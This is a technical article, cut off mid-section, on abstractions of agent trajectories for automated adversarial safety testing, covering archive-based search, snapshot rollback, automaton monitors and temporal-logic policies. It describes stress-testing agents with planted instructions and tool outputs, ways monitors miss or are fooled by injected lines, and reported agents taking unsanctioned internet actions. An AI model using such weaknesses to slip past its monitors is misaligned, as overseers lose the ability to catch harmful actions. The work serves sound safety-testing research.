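# Choosing abstractions of agent trajectories for adversarial safety search

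## How a safety search uses abstract states

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It receives a task, takes an action such as reading a file or sending a message, reads what the tool returned, and repeats these steps until the task ends. An adversarial safety search is an automated test of such an agent. A second program supplies the user messages, documents and tool outputs that the agent receives. It tries different sequences of these inputs until the agent does something its developers have prohibited or the search budget runs out.

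An agent has too many possible trajectories for a safety search to try them all, so the search can treat many of them as the same. An abstraction is the rule for which trajectories count as the same. With a bad abstraction, a search can run for days and report nothing, even though an unsafe behaviour lay two steps from the start.

### The history as the agent's state

The history of a run is the record of all messages, tool calls and tool outputs so far. A trajectory is the history of a complete run. Researchers often treat the history as the agent's *state*, meaning that it contains everything needed to predict what the agent will do next.

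For a language model this is close to true by construction, because the model keeps no memory of its own between calls. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, and the developer's program sends the full conversation with every request. (A beta feature, message threads, lets the server hold the conversation for a few minutes instead.) Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, write the history after t steps as

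hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Each o is an observation, such as a user message or a tool output, and each a is an action the agent took. Each step appends an action and then an observation to the history. The true state of the environment, such as the contents of a database, is separate from the history, and the agent never sees it directly.

The gap between an agent's history and the state of its environment matters to a tester because the history determines how likely each next action is, but a tool call's result depends on the environment. If every run starts from the same files, the tools are deterministic and nothing else changes the environment, then the history also determines the environment's state, since one could recompute it by repeating the calls. Real set-ups break these conditions when a background process changes a file, another customer changes a record on a remote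 server, or a login expires. Two runs can then have identical histories and still get different results from the same tool call.

The agent's behaviour is also probabilistic. Abichandani and colleagues point out that runs from an identical history can diverge, and that removing the randomness from the model's word choice does not fully prevent this, because floating-point arithmetic and hardware still vary. The history is still a usable state, but it determines only how likely each outcome is.

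The full history also holds much more than anyone needs. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) call it "sufficient by construction" but wholly unselective. They replaced it with short programs that keep only selected facts from each step. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, this cut what the agent had to read by up to 71%, and across both of their benchmarks they detected no systematic change in success. They tested whether the agent still completed its tasks. A safety search needs the smaller state to keep whatever bears on the unsafe behaviour, which a summary good enough for finishing the task may well drop.

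### A toy agent and its histories

One example is an agent that works inside a company and always complies. On each tester's turn, the search chooses one of four requests, and the agent then responds. The tester can ask the agent to read a public file (*public*), read a secret file (*secret*), post a message inside the company (*inside*), or post one outside it (*outside*).

A violation is a trajectory in which the agent posts outside at any point after reading the secret file, regardless of the post's content or what happens in between. Both (secret, outside) and (secret, public, inside, outside) are violations. The history (outside, secret) is not yet a violation, but another outside post would make it one.

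Because the agent always complies, the tester's turns determine the whole history, and there are 4ⁿ possible histories of n turns. That gives 16 after two turns, about a million after ten and about 1.1 trillion after twenty. At a thousand runs a second, trying every twenty-turn history would take roughly 35 years. Real agents produce even more histories because they can respond to the same turn in several ways. With b possible turns and r distinguishable responses, the count is (b·r)ⁿ, so fifty prepared messages and ten responses give about 31 trillion histories after five turns. Real users can type far more than fifty different messages.

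An abstraction is a function φ that maps each history to an abstract state. Histories that share an abstract state form a cell. For the toy agent, let φ return the set of kinds of turn that have occurred, ignoring order and repetition. There are only 2⁴ = 16 cells, however long the runs become. But this abstraction puts (secret, outside) and (outside, secret) in the same cell, even though only one of them is a violation.

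### The search loop

The search keeps an archive with one entry for each cell it has reached. Each entry is the cell's representative, a concrete history from which the search can continue.

```
archive ← { φ(empty history): empty history }
while budget remains:
    c  ← pick a cell from the archive
    h  ← restore archive[c]          # the cell's representative
    u  ← choose a tester's turn
    h' ← h, then u, then the agent's response and any tool outputs
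    if h' breaks the safety property: report h'
    c' ← φ(h')
    if c' is not in the archive: archive[c'] ← h'
```

If the archive already has an entry for c', the search treats the new history as already seen and drops it. This step, called matching, is what reduces the work of the search.

The search must check the full history for a violation before it matches the history's cell against the archive. Suppose the search has stored (secret) and (outside), and then extends (outside) to (outside, secret), which fills the cell {secret, outside}. Later it returns to (secret) and posts outside, which produces (secret, outside). This history is a violation, but its cell is already in the archive, so the search would drop it without reporting it if matching came first. The check can be done by a monitor, a small automaton that reads the history step by step.

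The archive of cells comes from two algorithms that were not designed for safety. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the first, MAP-Elites, for design problems. The user picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The features form a grid, and each cell keeps the fastest robot found so far with that height and weight. The algorithm repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes a slightly altered copy of its robot, tests the copy, and stores it if the cell for its height and weight is empty or holds a slower robot.

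In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) applied the archive to problems that unfold over time. Their hardest cases were old video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards. They argued that earlier learning programs lost track of promising places and rarely got back to them because they added random moves on the way. Go-Explore stores these places, returns to one without exploring on the way, and then takes up to 100 random steps. In the simplest version, each stored place, or cell, was the game screen shrunk to 11 by 8 grey pixels.

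The follow-up paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021), explains that MAP-Elites alters a solution and reruns it from the beginning, while Go-Explore extends a trajectory from where it stopped. This makes Go-Explore the closer precedent for agent testing, where an unsafe act may need long preparation. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) applies Go-Explore's loop to a tool-using language model whose files contain planted instructions. Its "state signature", the rule for deciding whether two trajectories are the same, is the function φ in the loop above.

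Go-Explore's rule for replacing representatives needs care when transferred to safety search. It replaces a cell's representative whenever it finds a trajectory to the same cell with a higher game score, or with the same score and fewer steps. Suppose φ returns only the last turn of the toy agent, and the trajectory (secret, inside) represents the cell "inside". This trajectory is one step from a violation. If the search finds the shorter trajectory (inside) and swaps it in, the cell's representative no longer includes the secret read. Ecoffet and colleagues recognized a related problem in 2019. Because a cell groups many states, a better route to cell B may no longer lead on to cell C, so they never spliced a new route into trajectories that had been built on the old one.

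### Snapshots and replay

The line "restore archive[c]" hides most of the engineering. How hard it is depends on how much of the situation lies outside the history.

Returning to an earlier state is easiest when the tools are simulated. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, one model (the auditor) tests another (the target) and makes up the results of the target's tool calls, so no real code runs. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes a rollback command that resets the target's conversation to a checkpoint while the auditor keeps its record of the abandoned branch. Nothing else needs restoring, because the target's environment consists only of the conversation and the declared tools. Anthropic has made Petri part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so searches that can roll back this way are in regular use. The weakness is that simulated scenarios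 may look unrealistic, and Petri uses a judge model to score how realistic each one looked.

To return an agent with real tools to an earlier point, a search must restore the environment as well as cut the conversation short. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaBox* that a coding agent deletes files and installs packages, and that these effects stay on disk whatever happens to the conversation. The search can restore the environment by replay, which starts from a clean copy and performs the recorded actions again, or by loading a snapshot of the files and the memory of running programs, saved at the chosen point. The files and the memory must be restored together, because a program left running after a file rollback still holds contents in memory that no longer exist on disk.

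Replay gets slower as histories get longer. Dong and colleagues measured a baseline that copied files and replayed actions. It took 14.2 seconds per return and spent about half of that time repeating old actions. Two existing snapshot systems took around half a second. DeltaBox, which records only what changed since the previous snapshot, took about 2 milliseconds. In tree searches on software-repair tasks, it cut the share of time spent saving and restoring from 39–51% to 1–2%. With returns that fast, a search that revisits old cells thousands of times can run far more turns in the same time. Go-Explore also benefited from loading a saved game state instead of replaying the moves, which reduced the number of simulated steps at least tenfold.

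Remote services are harder to restore, since the tester does not own them and usually cannot snapshot them. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the database altered. The system therefore logs a compensating action for each remote change, such as writing the old values back, and runs these actions when it rolls back. This works only for operations that can be undone, which excludes publishing a post that people have already read.

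Willison (2026) quotes an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. Restoring a snapshot would have reset the test machine but not the external servers. A search that repeatedly returns to the same point should therefore use simulated or sealed-off services by default.

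Timing is a less obvious cause of replay failure. In the Atari games, hazards move on a timer, and Ecoffet and colleagues explain that a random wait of up to 30 steps at the start is enough to make a memorised sequence of moves fail. An agent's replayed login can fail for the same reason.

Language models add a difficulty that the games did not have, because the agent may answer differently and reach a different state if the search replays only the tester's turns. To return to a representative, the search should also feed back the agent's recorded answers. Interfaces such as Anthropic's allow this because the caller supplies the earlier assistant messages. To confirm a violation, the tester should instead use a clean environment and let the agent answer afresh, to see whether the behaviour recurs.

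A tester who can supply earlier messages can also invent them. UK AISI regards tests that start a model partway through an existing trajectory as less direct evidence, because the model may never encounter such a context in the real world. This objection applies fully when the tester wrote the agent's earlier messages, but only weakly when the agent itself produced the restored history.

### Three jobs for one cell

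The search uses cells to determine whether a history counts as new and to help choose where to continue. At the end, the tester counts the cells to report coverage. A single abstraction may not suit all three uses.

In *Intelligent Go-Explore*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2024) separated some of these decisions. In each round, they prompted a language model to choose the most promising stored state, then an action to take from it, and separately to judge whether the result was interesting enough to store. The Atari experiments show that these decisions can be separated even when they use the same cells. Cells based on the player's position let Go-Explore favour places whose neighbours it had not yet visited. In the 2020 paper, this greatly improved results on Montezuma's Revenge but did little for Pitfall.

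The toy agent gives a simpler example of both over-splitting and over-merging. Making every history its own cell is over-splitting. Matching then never discards anything that matters, but the cells don't help the search choose where to continue, because all are equally new. Defining the cell as the number of turns taken so far is over-merging. It is a reasonable way to spread effort evenly over short and long runs, but a very poor test of novelty. If the search happens to try *public* first at every length, the archive fills with histories made up only of public reads. The search then drops every secret read as already seen, and it never finds a violation because no single turn after a string of public reads is one. Bhatt and colleagues found a milder case with a real model. An agent that refuses three quite different requests calls no tools each time, so a signature built from tool calls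 puts all three into one cell.

Ecoffet and colleagues tried to strike the balance automatically in 2020. For each candidate way of shrinking the game screen, they computed

O = H / L, with L = √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells that a sample of recent screens falls into, T is a target number, and H measures how evenly the screens spread over the cells, with 1 for perfectly even. The score is highest when there are T equally full cells. That served well for games, but it is no safeguard for a safety search. Take a sample with equally many toy histories of each length, and T equal to the number of lengths. The turn count, which can hide the violation for good, then gets the highest possible score.

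Coverage can mislead. Mouret and Clune define it as the number of cells a run fills out of all those that can be filled, and they warn that a cell may stay empty either because nothing could ever land there or because the search failed to reach it. The two cases look the same in the results. *T-MAP* (2026), a MAP-Elites search for prompts that lead agents into harmful tool use, sorts the prompts it finds into 64 cells by type of risk and style of attack. This grid is useful for reporting results, although the paper cautions that archive coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity. Its cells describe prompts and were not meant to mark points from which a run could continue.

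A full archive is even weaker evidence that no violation exists. The abstraction with 16 cells, which records the set of kinds of turn used so far, works well for judging novelty. Its cell {secret} can only hold histories in which the agent read the secret file and did nothing else, so a search that tries every turn from every representative will post outside from there and find the violation. But Mouret and Clune list the share of filled cells among the possible signals to stop, and a search that stops when its archive is full may do so before it posts outside from {secret}. If it happens to reach every cell that contains both *secret* and *outside* by reading the secret file last, it fills all 16 cells in 15 turns and reports complete coverage and no violation.

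## Stating the unsafe behaviour so that it can be tracked

The target in the toy search was exactly defined as an outside post at any point after a secret read. With a real agent, the tester has to write down an equally exact target before choosing an abstraction, because the wording determines which facts about the past affect the verdict. "The agent must not leak secrets" is too loose, because it could forbid every outside post after a secret read or only posts that repeat some of the secret. The second interpretation takes far more memory to check.

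### Breaches that a finite record can show

Many rules for agents are *safety properties*, a term from program verification. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run breaks it, a finite part of the record is enough to show the breach, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) showed that a mechanism that works by watching a program run and stopping it before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. This is because the mechanism has no information about the future or about other runs the program might have had.

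An obligation to act needs a deadline before a monitor can detect a violation. Suppose an agent must tell the customer when a payment fails. An unfinished run can't break this rule, because the message may still come. Schneider gives a similar example, a rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever, and notes that a maximum waiting time turns it into a safety property. A tester can likewise require the message within three turns, or treat the end of the run as the deadline. Either way, the monitor has to record that a message is due.

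### The monitor for the toy agent

Schneider's *security automaton* is a monitor for a safety property. It starts in one state and moves to another, or stays put, as it reads each step of the run. The first example in the paper forbids sending a message after reading a file, which is almost the toy agent's rule. That automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and rejects a run when it has no move to make. A search also needs to record the breach, so the toy monitor has a third state:

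| Current state | *public* | *secret* | *inside* | *outside* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret unread | Secret unread | Secret read | Secret unread | Secret unread |
| Secret read | Secret read | Secret read | Secret read | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

There are 85 histories of at most three turns, and the monitor sorts them like this:

| Turns | Histories | Secret unread | Secret read | Violated |
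|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 27 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 40 | 34 | 11 |

The only violation with two turns is (*secret*, *outside*). Four of the ten violations with three turns add one more turn after it. The other six break the rule only on their last turn. Three of these start with *secret*, then have any turn except *outside*, then end with *outside*. The other three have any turn except *secret* before (*secret*, *outside*).

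The same counting works for any length n. A history that never reads the secret has three choices at each turn, which gives 3ⁿ. A history that reads it without a later outside post has n places for the first secret read and three choices at each remaining turn, which gives n·3ⁿ⁻¹. All the others are violations:

4ⁿ − 3ⁿ − n·3ⁿ⁻¹

The monitor needs only its three states at any length.

A real record has to be translated into the four symbols. Schneider warns that an automaton captures a rule about sending only if its *Send* symbol covers every way of sending, including obscure ones. This is hard to ensure when an agent has a command line. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that appears to compare documents but sends a confidential design file to an outside server. A monitor that checks only tool names would record this only as a shell call.

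Simple mistakes in this translation can also change the results. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) replayed recorded agent runs through an existing monitor and used keywords to sort the tools into types. The keyword "ack", meant to catch approvals, also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools, and some read-only lookups were counted as approvals or payments. Fixing these errors raised detection of successful attacks from 61.6% to 70.1%.

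### The fewest states that will do

The toy monitor can't make do with fewer than three states. To see why, call two histories h and h′ equivalent for a rule if every continuation w gets the same verdict after both:

h ~ h′ if, for every w, hw is a violation exactly when h′w is

The histories (secret) and (public, secret, inside) are equivalent, since both become violations as soon as an outside post follows. The histories (outside) and (secret) are not equivalent, because adding *outside* makes only the second a violation. The continuation may also be empty, so a history that is already a violation is never equivalent to one that is not. There are therefore three classes, one for each state of the monitor.

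The number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton that gives the right verdicts (the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s). If there are infinitely many classes, no finite automaton can give the right verdicts. A tester can apply the definition directly by taking two histories and looking for a continuation that breaks the rule after only one of them. If such a continuation exists, the monitor has to distinguish the two histories.

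*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor. It is a shield, a program that checks an agent's tool calls against a written manual and blocks any that violate it. The shield represents a history by the requirements the rest of the run must still meet. In the paper's travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking and must finish with a successful booking. After the check, only the booking remains, however the agent got there.

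This equivalence depends only on the rule and does not account for which continuations the agent would go along with, so the monitor's states alone cannot serve as the search's cells.

### Agent rules as automata: ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that turns written policies into automata that read tool calls. A language model first translates each policy sentence into a formula with gaps. A fixed procedure fills the gaps with tests from a set vocabulary, such as "the agent called this tool" or "this argument matches this pattern". The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. At each proposed call, it evaluates the tests, updates the automaton's state, and blocks the call if the run can no longer comply with the policy. The same automaton can also score a recorded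 run.

The formulas use *temporal logic*, in which G means "at every step from here on" and ¬ means "not". One of their rules says that after a money-laundering check, nobody may modify the file. The toy rule has the same form:

G(secret → G ¬outside)

Xiao and colleagues tested four such rules on short runs in which each call looked legitimate on its own and only the order or number of calls broke the rule. ContrAgent detected all four breaches, which a guard that checks one call at a time cannot do.

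One of the four also has a formula that doesn't match its English version. The English rule requires reconfirmation before sending once the agent has read untrusted content. The printed formula only forbids sending until there has been a confirmation, and doesn't mention reading. If the user confirms first and the agent then reads an untrusted page and sends, the run satisfies the formula but breaks the English rule. Monitors for the two versions each need three states, but they group the histories differently. A tester should therefore check the formula by hand on a few short histories, including some with the events in an unexpected order.

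On SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks that the agent correctly left undone from 32% to 98%. Success on permitted tasks barely changed, at 90% against 91%. Putting the procedures in the prompt instead raised the share of forbidden tasks left undone to 94%, but lowered success on permitted tasks to 64%.

Xiao and colleagues' rules caught 75.1% of the violations across 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. Giving the monitor perfect information about the most influential test raised this only to 75.4%, so they attribute the remaining misses to rules that their library didn't contain. A search with the same library could reach one of those violations without reporting it.

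### Permission given earlier

Some rules depend on who did what, so a single yes-or-no fact about the past is not enough to check them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a shop's agent that must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number, and the agent looked up the order without checking who was asking. A monitor that records only whether someone has logged in would catch this, but would miss a customer who logs in and then asks about somebody else's order. The paper's rule therefore requires an earlier identity check that returned the order's owner. The owner's name may never have appeared in the history, so the system also queries the shop's database.

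A monitor needs more states when it must track each permission separately. In MENTOR's travel example, a distance check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. With k routes, each checked or unchecked, the monitor needs 2ᵏ states before any violation, or 1,024 for ten routes. It can't merge two histories that differ on whether a route was checked, because booking that route would be a violation in only one of them. In practice, the monitor can store the set of checked routes.

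Permissions can also expire. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that allows a data export only within 24 hours of consent. To check this rule, a monitor needs the time of each event as well as the order.

If a rule mentions approval, the test set-up has to let the user give approval during the run. Kekatos and colleagues found no explicit approvals in 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through planted instructions. The user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and has no chance to approve anything later. A rule such as "no payment without approval" therefore forbids every payment. On the banking tasks, their general rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. In τ-bench, where a simulated user keeps answering, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

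### Where the content came from

The toy rule ignores what the agent posts. A more precise rule would count only posts that contain information from the secret file, so the monitor would have to track where a post's content came from.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) does this with labels. In the simplest version, each piece of data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. Combined data takes the stricter label of each kind, so public trusted text plus secret untrusted text gives secret untrusted text. The conversation as a whole therefore has one of four labels. It is hard to tell which parts of a conversation influenced a model's answer, so the answer takes the combined label of everything the model read. Once the model reads secret data, every later post counts as secret, as in the toy rule.

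That caution can lead to what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Defining violations by such labels would flag harmless posts. Costa and colleagues reduce the problem by storing sensitive tool results in variables, which the agent can pass on without reading. This makes the monitor more precise, but it has to keep a label for every variable. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) also record which events may have influenced which others. One of their rules blocks an external message if it depends on both untrusted input and a secret. The record of influences grows with the run, although this rule alone needs only two yes-or-no labels per event.

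Labels on the conversation can still miss a flow. A shell command can copy a secret into another file without showing the agent any of it, and a later session can read the copy. Kim and colleagues therefore track which files each command opens and store labels in the files' metadata, where they persist across commands and sessions. A search that restores snapshots has to restore these labels too.

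An adversarial search can also corrupt the data the monitor relies on. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags transfers to any payee who hasn't appeared earlier in a proper account field. When they added one line in that format to each flagged run, the monitor accepted the payee in 94% of them. They then changed the rule to rely only on answers to lookups that the agent had made, and the added line no longer worked. The two versions gave identical verdicts on runs without that line, so a tester who checks the monitor only on ordinary runs wouldn't notice the flaw in the first version. A search that writes tool outputs could easily find it by chance.

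### Counts and sums

Tracking "at most two transfers" takes four states: none, one, two, and violated. A limit of N takes N + 2 states, so a limit of $10,000 on the total sent, counted in whole dollars, takes 10,002. Tracking a sum that has no limit can take unbounded memory. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its past values, but expects real policies to need only modest amounts of memory.

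ContrAgent keeps the automaton small by storing counters outside it. For the rule "at most two transfers", the automaton only needs to record whether the limit still holds. A history with no transfers and a history with two therefore share an automaton state, although one more transfer would break the rule only in the second. A tester who uses only the automaton's state loses the number of transfers, which the rule depends on.

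### Verdicts from a language-model judge

Some violations, such as dangerous medical advice, depend on meaning, and testers often ask a language model to judge them. Xiao and colleagues note that such verdicts vary between attempts, whereas the Myhill–Nerode definition assumes that each history has one fixed verdict. Even if the judge's verdicts were repeatable, there may be no small monitor that reproduces them, because the judge reads the whole transcript and any phrase might matter later. In the worst case, every history is its own equivalence class, and the monitor needs a separate state for each one.

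A judge can also change its verdict as the run continues. It might flag a threat after the second turn, then clear the full transcript because the agent apologised in the fifth. The tester can restore a safety property by counting a run as a violation if the judge flags it at any point, but this requires calling the judge after every turn.

Giving the judge a smaller job often works better. In MENTOR, a language model turns the request and any free-text tool outputs into values or labels from a short list, and an ordinary automaton does the tracking. For the toy agent, a judge could decide only whether each outside post reveals anything from the secret file. The monitor is then small again, but it can only be as accurate as the labels. Anand and colleagues found that a small commercial model labelled well enough, while open-weight models labelled poorly until the team fine-tuned one.

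It is unclear how many violations need a judge, and results from two of these papers differ. Both used R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 recorded runs. The five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues, based mainly on the type of tool, flagged 23.6% of the unsafe runs and 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent found 87.0% of the unsafe runs, and 97.0% of the runs it flagged were unsafe. Much of the gap is probably because ContrAgent's vocabulary includes text patterns and Xiao and colleagues drew its rules from the benchmark's own list of risks. Simple text patterns can apparently replace a judge in many cases if the expected harms are well described, but a tester looking for harms that nobody has listed shouldn't count on this.

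### Violations that no single run shows

Suppose a shop's agent refunds one customer and refuses another whose case is the same except for the name. Each history looks fine alone, since the agent is allowed to approve or refuse a refund. A monitor that reads only one history cannot detect the unequal treatment.

Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) gave such rules their name. An ordinary property classifies individual runs as acceptable or unacceptable, whereas a *hyperproperty* classifies whole sets of runs. Secret information flow is a standard example, because whether an agent's posts reveal a secret depends on what it would have posted if the secret had been different. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) extended temporal logic so that one formula can refer to several runs at once.

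A stricter rule about single runs can sometimes replace a hyperproperty. Costa and colleagues considered *non-interference*, which requires that secrets have no effect on anything an outsider can see. They found it too restrictive, because enforcing it would essentially mean forbidding publicly visible actions after any secret read. The toy rule forbids those actions, so it also blocks posts that reveal nothing. Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee that prevents direct copying but lets an observer learn something from which tools the agent calls.

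When no such substitute works, the tester can monitor several runs together. For the refund rule, a monitor could read two histories in step and track whether they still differ only in the customer's name. If they do and the refund decisions differ, it reports a violation. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* shows that finite automata can do this for a wide class of rules whose violations can be exposed by a fixed number of runs. However, the search space grows quickly with the number of runs compared. The toy agent has 64 three-turn histories, which form 4,096 ordered pairs.

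Randomness makes the comparison even harder. An agent may refund a customer on one attempt and refuse the same customer on the next, so a single pair of different outcomes is weak evidence of unequal treatment. If the agent approves 90% of requests from one group and 70% of identical requests from another, the violation is the difference in approval rates, and the tester has to run each case many times to measure it.

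## Which properties keep a violation reachable

Even an exact monitor can flag a violation only if the search produces a history that contains it, and that depends on which histories the search drops when it matches cells. The effect of dropping histories is easiest to isolate with a deterministic agent, which always gives the same response to the same turn after the same history. We also assume that the tester has a finite list of turns, that the search tries all of them from every representative, and that it never continues a history it has matched. Real agents are random and real budgets run out, but these assumptions exclude both, so any missed violation is due to the abstraction.

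### May and must transitions

Suppose the toy agent reads both files with one tool, `read`, and posts with two, `post_inside` and `post_outside`. A tester who sees only tool names might use the set of tools called so far as the signature, which gives eight cells, such as {read} and {read, post_outside}. Violations get a ninth cell, *violated*, which is possible because the search checks each history with the monitor before matching it.

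The turns connect these cells in two ways. For cells A and B and a turn u:

- A has a *may transition* to B under u if u leads at least one history in A to a history in B.
- A has a *must transition* to B under u if u leads every history in A to a history in B.

From {read}, the turn *inside* always leads to {read, post_inside}, so this is a must transition. The turn *outside* leads to {read, post_outside} in the public case and to *violated* in the secret case, so each of these is a may transition but not a must transition.

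A graph of all the may transitions is an *over-approximation*, which means it contains every real run but can also contain paths that no run follows. For example, one path goes from the start to {read} under *public* and then to *violated* under *outside*, although the real history (public, outside) is harmless. This path exists because (public) shares a cell with (secret), and *outside* leads to a violation after (secret). Such a false alarm is called *spurious*.

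A graph of only the must transitions is an *under-approximation*. Every path in it corresponds to a real run, but it leaves out many real runs. For the tool-name signature, the graph has no path to *violated*, because every cell containing `read` includes histories in which the agent read only the public file.

### Running the real system

*Predicate Abstraction with Under-Approximation Refinement* (Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser, 2007) describes a search that needs neither graph. It is the archive loop, except that it tries every possible step from every representative. It runs the actual program, keeps the full state of every point it may continue from, and uses the abstract state only for matching.

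The search only continues from states that the program actually reached, so it cannot report a spurious error, however crude the abstraction (their Lemma 2). A bad abstraction can only make the search miss errors.

In their first example, a program has one variable, x, and five locations, A to E. From A it goes either to B with x = 1 or to C with x = 0. Both branches continue to D without changing x. From D, the run with x = 1 reaches E with x = 2, and the run with x = 0 reaches E with x = 1. The abstraction keeps the location and whether x is below 2.

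A breadth-first search, which explores all short runs before longer ones, first reaches D through B and stores x = 1 there. When it later reaches D through C with x = 0, the abstract state is the same, so the search drops that run. It therefore never reaches E with x = 1 and would miss an error in that state. The must graph reaches even less, because it stops at D. If the abstraction also records whether x is below 1, it separates the two arrivals at D, and the search reaches everything.

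The toy agent has the same problem with the tool-name signature. Suppose the search always tries *public* before *secret*. From any representative, both turns lead to the same cell, so the search keeps the *public* read and drops the *secret* one. No representative then contains a secret read, and the search cannot reach a violation. It fills all eight ordinary cells in 32 turns, four from each of eight representatives, and finds no violation. If it tries *secret* first, (secret) becomes the representative of {read}, and an outside post from there is a violation.

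Păsăreanu and colleagues note this dependence on search order in general. When an abstraction merges two states that behave differently, the one the search visits first determines which part of the system it explores. A tester can therefore repeat the search with the turns shuffled. If each search picks a random order and keeps it throughout, it has a one-in-two chance of trying *secret* before *public* and finding the violation, so the chance that ten searches all miss it is 1 in 1,024. In some cases every order fails, and shuffling doesn't help.

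Imperfect abstractions often still work. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested five small programs with errors, some of which they had planted. Their first abstraction recorded only the conditions that each program tests before it acts. The search found four of the five errors on the first attempt, although for two of those four programs they could not show that the abstraction lost nothing. It found the fifth after they refined the abstraction once. This is encouraging, but the largest of the five searches covered only 356 concrete states, and the conditions could be read from the program text, which nobody can do for the conditions under which a language model will agree to a request.

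### Exact transitions

Păsăreanu and colleagues call a transition *exact* if the abstraction loses nothing at that step. When the agent responds to turn u after history h, the resulting history is hu. The step from h to hu is exact if u leads every history in h's cell into hu's cell, which means there is a must transition between the two cells.

Their Lemma 1 says that if exact transitions lead all the way from the start to some state, then the search visits that state's cell. It may visit the cell through a different state. The proof goes one step at a time:

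1. The search begins at the start, so it has visited the start's cell.
2. Suppose the search has visited the cell of h through a representative r, and the step from h to hu is exact.
3. The search tries u from r. By exactness, ru is in the same cell as hu.
4. The search either stores ru or drops it because it has already visited that cell. In both cases it has visited the cell of hu.

Because *violated* contains only violations, a search that visits it has found one. Matching therefore leaves a violation reachable if every step towards it is exact.

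In the toy agent, the step from the start to (secret) is exact. The step from (secret) to (secret, outside) is not, because the same turn leads somewhere else from (public). Lemma 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the search finds the violation, and whether it does depends on the order. Exactness is thus sufficient but not necessary.

For ordinary programs, an automated theorem prover can try to prove exactness from the source code. For an agent built on a language model, testing can't prove exactness, but it can disprove it by finding one turn that sends two histories in the same cell to different cells.

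### Errors that need only one witness

Must transitions are stricter than bug-finding requires. In *Abstraction for Falsification*, Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh point out that a proof of correctness has to cover every concrete state in an abstract state, whereas an error is real if a single concrete state has it. They therefore add a backward version, *must−*, and call the ordinary kind *must+*. A *must−* transition from A to B means that every concrete state in B has a predecessor in A.

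They illustrate this with the instruction x := x − 3 and the abstract state "x is above 6". The transition from this state to itself is must−, because any result above 6 came from a number also above 6. It is not must+, because 7, 8 and 9 all drop to 6 or below.

If must− steps lead from A to B and must+ steps lead from B to C, then some concrete state in A leads to some concrete state in C, because every state in B can be reached from a state in A and leads to a state in C. The reverse order doesn't guarantee this, since the states in B that can be reached from A may not be the ones that lead to C.

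This kind of reasoning can find errors that a search with matching misses. Suppose the toy signature lists the tool names in order, and violations with different lists get separate cells. Every history with the list [read] can be reached from the start in one turn, and every violation with the list [read, post_outside] comes from a history with the list [read]. Two must− steps therefore connect the start to a violation, even though a search that tries *public* first will miss it.

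However, the argument holds only if the last cell isn't empty. This is easy to check for "x is above 6", and for a toy agent whose behaviour is fully described. For a real agent, knowing that a cell of violations isn't empty means already knowing that a violation exists. Ball and colleagues' method therefore suits the parts of a test whose code the tester can read, such as the tools, better than it suits the model.

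Running the system also finds reachable states that must transitions miss. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the example of a program that subtracts 1 from x while x ≥ 0, with an abstraction that records only whether x ≥ 0. The step from x ≥ 0 to x < 0 isn't must+, since 5 goes to 4, and it isn't must−, since no x ≥ 0 goes to −5. But a search that runs the program from x = 0 reaches −1 in one step.

### Bisimulation

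A stronger condition on the abstraction makes the search complete in every order. A relation ~ between histories is a *bisimulation* if, whenever h ~ h′:

- the monitor gives h and h′ the same verdict, and
- for every turn u, hu ~ h′u.

This is the deterministic case of the definition that Păsăreanu and colleagues use. Applying the second condition repeatedly shows that any sequence of turns gets the same verdicts after h as after h′. Two histories are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates them.

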